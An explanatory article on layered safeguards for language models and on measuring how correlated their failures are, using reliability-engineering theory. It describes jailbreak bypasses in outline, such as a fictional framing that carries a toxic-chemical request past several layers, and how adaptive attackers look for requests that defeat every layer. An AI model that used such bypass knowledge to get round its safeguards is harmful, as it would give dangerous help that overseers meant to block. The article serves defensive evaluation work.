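# Designing for diversity in AI safeguard stacks

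## What is a safeguard stack, and in what ways can its layers differ?

A safeguard stack is the set of protections a developer places in and around a deployed language model to keep people from getting harmful help from it. Each protection is a layer. One layer is the model's own training to decline certain requests. Others are separate programs that check who is asking, what the person typed or what the model wrote back. Developers build the most extensive stacks to prevent help with chemical weapons, biological weapons and cyberattacks, though many of the same protections also deal with fraud, spam and abusive images.

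Stacks vary a good deal in size. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a short one: training on examples of correct refusals, a fixed text restating the safety policy at the start of every conversation, and filters on incoming requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a longer one that adds classifiers inside and outside the model, account enforcement, and special access for vetted users. Layering safeguards in this way is usually called defense in depth. The reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), is that no single mechanism is a perfect defense, but the combination makes the model very difficult to misuse.

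### Two requests on their way through a stack

Suppose two people use the same chatbot. One asks how to scale up production of a restricted toxic chemical. The other, a student, asks why some household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed. The requests share a lot of vocabulary, but a good stack blocks the first and lets the chatbot answer the second. The order of layers below is typical, though no developer follows it exactly.

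The first check is an access control, which ignores the text and limits who may use a capability based on identity, account history or approval. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with full safeguards, for the general public, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. An access control can also change how later layers behave. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, its model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. Both people in the example have ordinary accounts with clean histories, so both requests pass this check.

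The next layer is a rule-based filter, a fixed, hand-written test such as a blocklist, a pattern match or a permission check. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one that compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Other rules govern actions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends fixed controls wherever a security requirement can be expressed outside the model, such as narrow tool permissions, lists of approved network destinations and human sign-off on irreversible operations. A rule-based filter acts before the model runs or just before an action takes effect, and it either blocks the request or action or refers it to a person. A blocklist containing the toxic chemical's name stops the first request if the person used that name,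 but not if they described the substance in other words.

An input classifier also reads only the request, but developers train it on labeled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. It typically returns a score, which the system compares with a threshold. Many input classifiers are guard models, which are separate language models trained to label requests or answers as harmful or harmless. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) cites Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, as an example of a control that is separate from the conversational model and so does not rely on that model's refusals. Developers also choose what to include in "the request". *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) advises them to build filters that handle common text encodings and text extracted from images, and that take in the earlier conversation, since a person can spread a harmful aim over several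 messages.

A conversation can continue after a classifier flags a request. When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires, the system sends the request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. In the example, the first person has put the request inside a piece of fiction, and it scores just under the threshold. The student's question scores low, so both requests reach the model.

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safeguards for Google's models, calls this the first line of defense and names two common methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains the model using people's judgments of answers, while Constitutional AI uses judgments from an AI rater. The model responds based on the whole conversation, including any developer instructions at the top, and any refusal happens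 as it writes. It can decline outright or give a safe partial answer, but it can't suspend an account. In the example, the first person's fictional framing works as a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request that gets harmful help despite the safeguards, and the model starts to answer.

An activation probe is a small classifier that monitors the model's internal activity while the model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe takes these numbers as input instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes its score as a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Because the model computes *h* anyway, the probe adds very little computation, whereas a separate text classifier can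 add noticeable delay and expense. However, each probe is specific to one model. OpenAI trains new probes for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

When the probe fires in OpenAI's stack, the system withholds further text from the user while a second check determines whether the answer really is harmful. The text then resumes or stops for good. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger set of classifiers. This is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute covers everything and one that uses more handles only the suspicious cases. If the probe fires on the student's question because it mentions poisonous gas, the second check clears it, and the student notices a short pause at most. The probe's score stays low on the first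 request.

An output classifier reads only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic that runs while the answer is being generated. After each token, it estimates *p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)*, the probability that the complete answer will count as harmful (*y* = 1) given the first *k* tokens, and the system stops the output once the estimate passes a threshold. Detecting harmful content and stopping the output are engineered separately, and in one round of testing an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the content.

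One variant of this layer, an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with its request, which may matter when the request has given ordinary words a hidden meaning. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes another, in which the protected model, rather than a second model, re-reads its own answer in a fresh context with an instruction to review it for harm. If the review finds any, a refusal replaces the answer. In the example, the output classifier stops the first person's answer when production steps begin to appear, and it lets the student's answer finish.

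The last layer reviews logs hours or days later. It covers many conversations at once, so it can pick up patterns that no single message shows. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then analyzes the summaries for signs of trouble at the account level. For its most capable models, it keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests. Log review can't take back an answer someone has already received, but it can lead to a warning, a restriction or a ban, and its findings can be used to repair other layers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company strengthened its safeguards using what it learned from the operations it disrupted. If the first person tries the chemical question again in a dozen wordings, the log review may connect the attempts, and the account check, which is the first layer, will turn that person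 away the next time.

### Bypasses and false positives

Each of these layers can fail in two ways. A bypass occurs when a harmful request gets past a layer. In the example, the first request bypassed the account check, the blocklist, the input classifier, the model's refusal training and the probe before the output classifier stopped it. A false positive occurs when a detector flags a harmless request as harmful, as the probe did with the student's question.

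A false positive is less serious than a false refusal, in which a harmless request gets no answer because a filter blocked it or the model declined. The student's request triggered a false positive but not a false refusal, because the probe could only escalate it. Much of designing a stack is deciding which layers can block a request on their own and which can only escalate it.

A detector may give each request a score *s* and flag those at or above a threshold *τ*. Its bypass rate is the probability that *s* < *τ* for a harmful request, and its false positive rate is the probability that *s* ≥ *τ* for a harmless one. Lowering *τ* reduces the bypass rate but raises the false positive rate. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign, and calls this zone the safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026),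 the margin for biology was at first so wide that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but did it because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic.

Bypasses also differ in severity, which a simple count doesn't measure. Anthropic distinguishes between minor, narrow harmful, and universal jailbreaks. Minor ones reach only into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, narrow harmful ones unlock one specific dangerous behavior, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviors.

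In the simplest safeguard stack, any layer can block a request. Each added layer therefore gives the stack another chance to stop a harmful request, but also another chance to block a harmless one by mistake.

### How layers can differ

A second layer is useful to the extent that it stops requests the first one misses. An exact copy of the first layer would stop none of them, so designers look for layers that differ. Two layers can differ in at least seven ways.

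The most visible difference between layers is their mechanism. A blocklist matches strings, a guard model applies what it has learned from examples, and a probe computes a weighted sum. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) sort the seven safeguards they study into families by mechanism. They also mark whether each one is learned or, like a fixed safety prompt, involves no training of its own.

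A layer's signal is what it reads, which may be the request, the answer, both together, the model's activations or the account's history. A disguise that works on one signal may not work on another. For example, an encoded request can look harmless even though the answer is plainly dangerous, while a plainly dangerous request may produce an encoded answer that looks harmless.

A layer's base model is the general-purpose network the developer built it from. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers from Claude models, the same family as the model the classifiers protect. A model that reviews its own output uses the same network to write and to review. If a base model failed to learn something, such as an obscure language, the layers built from it may not understand it either.

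Layers can share training data even when they have nothing else in common. OpenAI does the biological part of its refusal training separately from its classifier training. It says this is "to decorrelate our safeguards", that is, to keep them from failing together.

The specification states what a safeguard must stop, and the implementation is the system built to stop it. For Sharma and colleagues, the specification is a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. It lists scaling up the production of restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining the properties of household chemicals as harmless, which determines how to classify both requests in the example. If a constitution leaves out a kind of harm, every classifier that follows it will let that harm through. A constitution can also cause false positives. When Anthropic wanted fewer of them in biology, it rewrote the constitution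 first and then retrained the classifier.

Layers can also differ in vendor, the organization that supplies them, though this difference is mostly a combination of the others. A layer from a second company probably has a different base model, data and policy, but none of these is guaranteed, since two companies can start from the same public model or dataset.

Layers also differ in when they act. A layer that acts before the model writes anything must rely on the user's request. One that acts during or after the answer can use the model's output, and log review can use weeks of behavior.

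Two layers can differ in one of these respects and be identical in another. For example, a developer might fine-tune two input classifiers from different base models on the same dataset. If the people who labeled the data marked a dangerous procedure as harmless, both classifiers will tend to learn the mistake despite their different base models. The table compares this pair with two others. The second pair is a classifier and a linear probe trained on the same data, based on a note by Sharma and colleagues that the labeled data from their constitution could also train linear probes. The third pair is a model's refusal training and the same model's review of its own answers.

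| Respect | Two input classifiers, different base models, one dataset | Output classifier and activation probe, one dataset | Refusal training and the model's review of its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | same | different | different |
| Signal read | same | different | different |
| Base model | different | different, if the classifier has its own | same |
| Training data | same | same | same |
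| Specification | same | same | largely the same |
| Vendor | same | same | same |
| Time of action | same | same | different |

Both layers in the second pair depend on the same set of labels, although the pair looks the most diverse from outside because one layer reads text and the other reads numbers inside a network.

Designers combine different kinds of layers in the hope that they will fail on different requests. Sharma and colleagues invoke the "swiss-cheese" model from the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents, in which every slice has holes but a stack has no gap all the way through unless the holes line up. Different designs don't guarantee that two layers will fail on different requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that all the layers in their stack surround the same model, whatever their mechanism. They suggest that an input that pushes this model away from its safe behavior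 may also be one on which a probe or filter attached to the model is more likely to err. They add that earlier work on combined safeguards inferred different failures from different-looking mechanisms and did not measure the failures.

Measuring them means giving the same harmful requests to both layers and recording each verdict separately. This requires the ability to switch layers off one at a time, which outsiders seldom have. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had this kind of access for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received variants of one underlying OpenAI model with full production safeguards, with the external biological classifiers disabled, and with no biological safeguards.

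## How much protection does a second layer add when failures are correlated?

Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each miss 10% of harmful requests. The usual way to estimate how many get past both is to multiply the two rates, which gives 1%. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), layering rests on the claim that if the layers fail independently, an attack's probability of success is the product of their miss rates.

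The result is right only if the output classifier misses 10% of the harmful requests that the input classifier let through. Those requests aren't a random sample. Many got through because they were well disguised or concerned an obscure subject, and the output classifier may be more likely to miss them too. The protection a second layer adds depends on the conditional bypass rate, the share of harmful requests passing the first layer that also pass the second.

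In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that multiplying two layers' miss rates accurately predicted how often both would miss the same action for one pair of layers, but not for another. The test set held 560 actions that an AI agent might propose and that a safeguard should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their failures had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% that multiplication predicts.

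### The joint bypass rate

Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the bypass rates of two layers. The covariance of their failures is the probability that both fail minus the product *p₁p₂*. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)) and √(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)), gives the failure correlation *ρ*, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how far the layers fail on the same requests. Rearranging gives the joint bypass rate:

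*P*(both fail) = *p₁p₂* + *ρ*√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

This is an exact identity, and it reduces to multiplying the two failure rates when *ρ* = 0. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that it applies to two layers that judge the same input. In a running stack, one layer may alter the prompt before the next layer sees it, so rates measured by giving both layers the same input may no longer apply.

For two layers that each miss 10%, the square root equals 0.09, so the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

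| Failure correlation | Harmful requests that pass both layers | Conditional bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Yang's two judges had a correlation of about 0.43, by the same formula.

For a given positive correlation *ρ*, multiplying the layers' bypass rates underestimates the joint rate by a larger factor as the layers get better. If both layers have bypass rate *p*, the true joint rate is 1 + *ρ*(1 − *p*)/*p* times the product. At *ρ* = 0.5, that factor is 5.5 for layers that miss 10% and about 50 for layers that miss 1%. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two steps each fail 5% of the time. Independence would imply a joint rate of 0.25%, but with the measured correlation of about 0.3 it is 1.67%.

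Some designers try to correct for correlation without using the identity. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed framework for protecting government chatbots, multiplies the layers' bypass rates, which it estimates from the literature, but warns that layers that all interpret meaning are likely to fail together. To adjust for this, it raises the product to the power 1 − *ρ* and multiplies it by the worst layer's bypass rate raised to the power *ρ*. For two layers with 10% bypass rates and *ρ* = 0.5, this gives 3.2%, while the identity gives 5.5%. The formula underestimates the joint bypass rate when *ρ* is a measured failure correlation.

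Correlation has the opposite effect on false positives if any single layer can block a request. The stack then blocks a harmless request whenever at least one layer flags it, which happens less often if the layers tend to flag the same requests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) states the general rule that assuming independence understates how often all components fail together and overstates how often at least one fails. Two layers that each flag 5% of harmless requests would flag 9.75% between them if they were independent, but about 8.3% at a correlation of 0.3. The correlation on harmless requests may differ from the one on harmful requests, so a developer has to measure both.

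### When one layer is better than the other

Two layers with different bypass rates can't have a correlation of 1. That would require them to fail on exactly the same requests, and then their rates would be equal. The joint rate can be no higher than the smaller of the two rates, which limits the correlation. If *p₁* is the smaller rate, Yang gives the maximum as

*ρ*max = √(*p₁*(1 − *p₂*) / (*p₂*(1 − *p₁*)))

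For layers that miss 2% and 10%, the maximum correlation is 0.43. At that value, every request that passes the better layer also passes the weaker one, so the weaker layer adds nothing. If both layers miss 10%, however, each layer still stops about half of what the other lets through at a correlation of 0.43. Because the protection a second layer adds at a given correlation depends on both miss rates, Yang reports each correlation both as a raw value and as a fraction of its maximum.

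A correlated layer can still be worth adding. If *c* is the conditional bypass rate, the second layer lowers the share of harmful requests that get through by *p₁*(1 − *c*), which is above zero whenever it stops anything the first layer missed. At *ρ* = 0.5, adding a second layer with a 10% bypass rate cuts the overall bypass rate from 10% to 5.5%. This nearly halves the number of successful attacks, though an independent layer would reduce it much further.

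A correlated second layer can protect better than an independent one if it misses fewer harmful requests. Suppose a developer has one layer that misses 10% of them and needs a second. A guard model also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the existing layer. A blocklist misses 60%, but its misses are independent. With the guard model, 5.5% of harmful requests get through both layers, compared with 6% with the blocklist. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly warn that a program version that differs greatly from its partner may be so unreliable that two versions built by the better method would be safer.

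### Why independent work produces correlated failures

Engineers met this problem decades ago in safety-critical software. Some projects had separate teams write the same program and ran the versions together, hoping that their bugs would differ. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that such versions should be expected to fail together more often than chance would suggest, even if the teams work independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

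They define a function *θ*(*x*), the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input *x*. Applied to safeguards, *x* is a harmful request and *θ*(*x*) is the chance that a layer built in a given way will miss it. Suppose a developer builds two such layers independently. On one particular request, each misses with probability *θ*(*x*), so both miss with probability *θ*(*x*)². The joint bypass rate over all requests is the average of *θ*(*x*)², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

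*P*(both fail) = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Unless every request is equally difficult, the variance is positive, which makes the joint failure rate higher than the product of the two layers' individual failure rates.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to catch, and each layer misses them with probability 0.02. The other 10% are hard, and each layer misses them with probability 0.82. Each layer's overall bypass rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82, or 10%. The rate at which requests bypass both layers is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%. The failure correlation is 0.64, even though the layers fail independently on any given request.

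The layers' failures are correlated because a harmful request that gets past one layer is more likely to be hard. Hard requests make up 10% of harmful requests but 82% of those that get past one layer. The other layer therefore faces mostly hard requests and misses 68% of the harmful requests that reach it. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the same effect with two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and someone picks one condition at random for both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

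The benefit of adding versions depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs, rather than on how low it is on average. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a system that follows the majority vote of several programs, where the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty they considered plausible, reaching that rate would take seventeen.

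A 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supports the theory. As Littlewood and colleagues recount, it produced 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that followed a majority vote were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were less reliable than some single versions. Eckhardt and Lee's result is also about averages, and they note that two particular programs may fail on completely separate inputs. Developers therefore have reason to expect correlation, but they need to measure a given pair to find out how much it has.

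### Layers built to fail differently

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both versions come from the same development process, so the same inputs tend to be hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions built by different methods, for instance in different programming languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, *θA* or *θB*, and a covariance takes the place of the variance:

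*P*(both fail) = (mean of *θA*)(mean of *θB*) + covariance of *θA* and *θB*

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the requests that are hard for one kind of layer tend to be easy for the other, and both layers then fail on the same request less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the two layers in the earlier example have different weaknesses, so that one does badly on requests in obscure languages and the other on requests full of technical jargon. Each kind makes up 10% of harmful requests, with no overlap. As before, each layer misses 82% of its own hard kind and 2% of everything else, so its overall bypass rate is still 10%. Only 0.36% of harmful requests now get past both layers, compared with 6.8% when the layers had the same weakness and 1% if their failures were independent.

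In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. Littlewood and Miller had calculated correlations from two experiments. Data from Knight and Leveson's experiment gave a positive correlation. The other experiment, which used deliberately planted errors, gave a negative one, but Littlewood and colleagues called that case contrived.

If several methods are equally good in other respects and the system fails only when every version fails, the best design provably uses all the methods and spreads them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. This favors mixing safeguard methods over repeating one, provided the methods are about equally good, but it doesn't establish how much mixing will help.

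Layers that read different inputs can still fail together. Littlewood and colleagues discuss protection systems whose channels use different physical sensors. One sensor can break without affecting the other, but the programmers of the two channels may still find the same situations hard to handle.

Diversity may also fade over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Something similar could happen in a stack if the developer retrains every layer on the same results from red-teaming (authorized attempts to defeat safeguards to test them). Each layer would catch more of those attacks, but weaknesses the red team overlooked would be more likely to remain in every layer.

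### Three or more layers

With two layers, the bypass rates and the correlation determine the joint rate exactly. With three or more, the bypass rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine the all-layer failure rate, which is the share of harmful requests that every layer misses.

The table shows two imaginary stacks, each with layers A, B and C. Harmful requests come in four equally common types.

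| Request type | Layers that fail in the "never" stack | Layers that fail in the "quarter" stack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

The failure rates of individual layers and pairs don't determine how often all three layers of a stack fail together. Two stacks could each have three layers that fail on half the requests, with any two failing together on a quarter of them. Every pair is then independent (½ × ½ = ¼), with zero correlation. But the three layers might never all fail together in one stack, and do so on a quarter of requests in the other. If all three layers were fully independent, they would fail together on one eighth of requests.

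The numbers come from a proof by Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, that the pairwise failure rates of three or more components don't determine how often all of them fail. Chen presents this as an application of a classical fact. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, say that one of the earliest examples of three events that are independent in pairs but not as a group is credited to Bernstein.

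Ramachandra and Natarajan also calculated the worst case. Eleven events that each happen 10% of the time, and are independent in every pair, can all happen together 1% of the time. Eleven safeguard layers could fail this way if all of them failed on the same 1% of harmful requests and exactly one failed on each of the others. Any two of these layers would let through 1% of harmful requests, and so would all eleven, whereas multiplying the eleven failure rates would predict one in a hundred billion.

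Such a neat pattern is unlikely in practice, but it is easier to imagine a small set of requests that defeats every layer. Chen models this as a "common shock" in which every layer fails on a fraction *π* of inputs, and each fails independently with probability *α* on the rest. The probability that all *m* layers fail is then *π* + (1 − *π*)*αᵐ*, so adding layers can never reduce it below *π*.

If *π* = 1% and *α* is set so that each layer still misses 10% overall, the correlation between any two layers is only about 0.09, which looks close to independence. For five layers, multiplying the miss rates gives 0.001% of harmful requests getting through, but the actual figure is 1%, a thousand times as many. Chen found that 67 language models all failed on the same problems more often than their pairwise correlations implied, though the test measured mathematical ability, not safeguards.

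A developer can avoid the problem by extending the conditional bypass rate to the third layer. The all-layer failure rate equals A's bypass rate, times B's rate among requests that bypassed A, times C's rate among requests that bypassed both A and B. This is ½ × ½ × 0 for the "never" stack and ½ × ½ × 1 for the "quarter" stack. Only the last factor differs, and measuring it requires testing C on requests that bypassed both A and B, which may be very rare in a good stack.

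### When an attacker chooses the requests

Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution. That may be reasonable for a flight computer, since the weather it encounters doesn't depend on where its bugs are. The assumption doesn't hold for safeguards, because attackers change their attempts in response to the safeguards in place.

In the example with easy and hard requests, the joint bypass rate was 6.8% because only one request in ten was hard. An attacker who learns which requests are hard can send only those, and 67% of them will pass both layers. The failure correlation among these requests is zero, since they are all equally difficult. The correlation measured on an attacker's requests can therefore be low even when protection is very poor.

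The pair with separate weaknesses let through only 0.36% of requests because no request was hard for both layers. But attackers also have a reason to look for one that is, even when the layers are deliberately different and such requests are rare in ordinary traffic. A single reliable method of getting past both layers would be enough, since an attacker could use it repeatedly and share it. We can infer little from the average joint rate about whether such a method exists or how long it would take to find.

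The bypass rates and correlations in this section therefore depend on the requests tested as well as on the layers. Yang used a fixed set of actions with no adaptive attacker, and says the results are not worst-case figures. An attacker who knows the fixed rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked in one part of the test set, which covered subjects the rules weren't written for.

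Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded a more extreme change in a filter that blocks improbable-looking text. It blocked all 100 harmful requests when they carried a fixed, machine-generated suffix, but none of them when an automated attack placed them among fluent sentences. In both tests, the filter's failure correlation with any other layer is undefined because the standard deviation of its failures is zero.

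## How can the rate at which one attack passes two layers be estimated?

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that testing whether two layers fail together by attacking each one and comparing which harmful aims get through answers a different question from the one designers usually have in mind. They distinguish three quantities.

Behavior-level co-vulnerability is the extent to which an attacker working on each layer separately can get the same harmful aims, such as producing a particular toxin, past each one. The attacker can use different wording for each layer. Prompt-level co-failure is the extent to which two layers miss identically worded requests, and the joint and conditional bypass rates both measure it. The assembled-stack residual is the share of aims an attacker achieves with every layer switched on.

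Suppose a tester has ten harmful aims and two layers, A and B. Layer A stops all ten aims when they are written as fiction but none when they are written as riddles, and B does the reverse. If the tester writes each aim both ways and gives both layers the same twenty requests, none passes both. The tester still can't tell how well the stack would withstand a patient attacker. The attacker may find another style that passes both layers and achieve all ten aims, but will achieve none if no such style exists.

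Testing the layers separately on shared requests can also overestimate the rate. Suppose attackers can get only one aim past each layer, and it is the same aim for both. The tester takes 100 requests from old logs, and 60 of them are wordings of that aim that pass both layers when each is tested separately. In the assembled stack, A rewrites each request before B reads it, and none of the rewritten requests gets through.

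| Situation | Aims reachable past each layer separately | Shared requests that pass both layers | Aims achieved against the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No style passes both layers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| An untested style passes both layers | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| One weak aim dominates the test, and A rewrites requests | 10% | 60% | 0% |

An attack on the stack can achieve aims that attacks on the separate layers did not. If the layers only allow or block requests, anything that passes the stack also passes each layer alone, so an unlimited search would find it whether it targeted the stack or a single layer. But real searches are limited and partly random, so searches against the separate layers can miss it.

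A developer choosing between candidate layers needs results from testing them on the same requests, because the formula for the joint bypass rate assumes shared requests. Measuring what the finished stack lets through requires attacking the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their work described the layers as failing "on the same inputs" when they had attacked each layer separately.

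### Collecting the verdicts

The tester first has to decide what counts as a miss. Some layers can refer a case to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. In Yang's test of safeguards for AI agents, one judge referred 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8% if it didn't. Switching rules reversed five of the study's conclusions. Referrals only help if a person is there to review them, so the right rule depends on the deployment.

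The tester then runs every layer on every request, including requests that an earlier layer would have blocked. In normal operation, the output classifier never sees what the input classifier stopped. The logs therefore give the output classifier's conditional bypass rate, measured on attacks that the input classifier missed, but not its overall bypass rate. Without the overall rate, the developer can't calculate the failure correlation or predict what would happen if someone replaced the input classifier.

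Running a layer in shadow, where it records a verdict but doesn't act on it, solves this because the request continues to the next layer. Testing an output classifier this way requires the model to answer even the requests that the input classifier flagged. A layer that changes the conversation, such as a safety reminder added to the prompt, can't be run in shadow because it gives no verdict. The tester instead has to generate a separate answer with that layer on and judge whether the answer is harmful.

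The estimate also depends on which requests are tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack against each of seven layers and against the unprotected model, with 100 harmful aims per target. They then gave all 800 requests to every layer, so the test included requests tailored to each layer's weaknesses.

Small flaws in the test setup can spoil the comparison. Yang's test cases included human-written descriptions that sometimes named the threat. Showing these descriptions to a judge cut its misses from seven to zero on one part of the test set, so Yang hid them for the main results. Yang also logged which model answered each call. For one judge, a different version from the one requested answered 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those only the log entry revealed the substitution.

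### Ruling out other causes of correlation

Two layers can appear to fail together mainly because of how the underlying model behaves. The simplest check is to send the same requests to the model with no safeguards. If two layers block nothing, harmful answers get through both whenever the model complies, and their failure correlation is 1. Alotaibi and Ahmed found such a pair, and each layer's results exactly matched those of the unprotected model. The same check can also identify a layer that blocks many requests, but only ones that would not have produced a harmful answer anyway.

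Chance also affects which of an attack's aims succeed. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their attack on the unprotected model from different random starting points and measured how closely the runs agreed on which aims succeeded. The average correlation was 0.62. A correlation of 0.6 between two separately attacked layers is therefore no evidence that they share a weakness.

Two runs aren't enough to set this reference level. On a second model, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.50, but adding a third lowered the average correlation to 0.30. The reference level also applies only to separate attacks, since Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't repeat their test on shared requests.

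Some harmful aims are also easier to achieve than others, which produces correlation as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjust for this with a statistical model:

log-odds that aim *i* gets past layer *d* = *α_d* + *u_i*

Here *α_d* measures how weak the layer is, and *u_i* measures how easy the aim is, whichever layer is in place. The tester can use repeated attacks to estimate how much *u_i* varies. The tester can then calculate the correlation two layers would have if the ease of the aim were all they shared, and compare it with the observed correlation.

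This adjustment helps explain a correlation but doesn't make the stack safer. If the same easy aims get past both layers, harmful answers still reach the user, so a developer estimating protection should use the unadjusted joint rate. The adjusted figure is more useful for deciding whether a different second layer would help, but it is imprecise. Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses among judges, depending on the definition of a miss and the other layers used to score difficulty.

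The grader that decides whether an answer is harmful, often a language model with a scoring guide, can also distort the results. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated identical calls to their grader, the verdicts disagreed in 4.7% of pairs. Two layers that let through the same answer could therefore receive different labels and look more diverse than they are. To prevent this, the researchers used the majority of five judgments as the single verdict for each distinct text.

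Their grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. A second grader judged 167 of those harmful, so it would have been wrong to count them all as harmless. Repeating the automated grading wouldn't reveal a consistent bias, so one of the researchers also labeled 618 answers, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the automated verdicts. The researcher labeled 494 of them harmful, while the automated graders labeled 402 harmful.

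### How many requests a test needs

Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmful requests pass layer one, and 10 of those 50 also pass layer two. The estimated conditional bypass rate is 20%, but its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 34%. The interval is wide because only 50 of the 1,000 requests provide information about this rate.

These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. A more familiar formula gives the interval *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases. If none of the 50 requests passes layer two, this interval has zero width, which would imply that the layer stops every request. The exact interval extends to about 7%, because a layer that passes 7% of requests would still stop all 50 about one time in forty.

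In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulated data to test the familiar confidence interval formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson method, which gives about 11% to 33% for 10 out of 50. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals valid but wider than necessary.

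All these intervals assume that the 50 requests are independent. If they are ten wordings each of five aims, they contain much less information. If outcomes for the same aim have a correlation of 0.5, the standard adjustment divides 50 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, so the sample is equivalent to about nine independent requests. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters also fails on small samples, and favor a Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters vary.

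The problem gets worse as the layers improve, because fewer requests reach the next layer. Each row of the table covers 1,000 harmful requests, and layer two misses 20% of those that reach it.

| Layer one's bypass rate | Requests that pass layer one | Requests that pass both | 95% interval for the conditional bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 17% to 24% |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 10% to 34% |
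| 1% | 10 | 2 | 3% to 56% |

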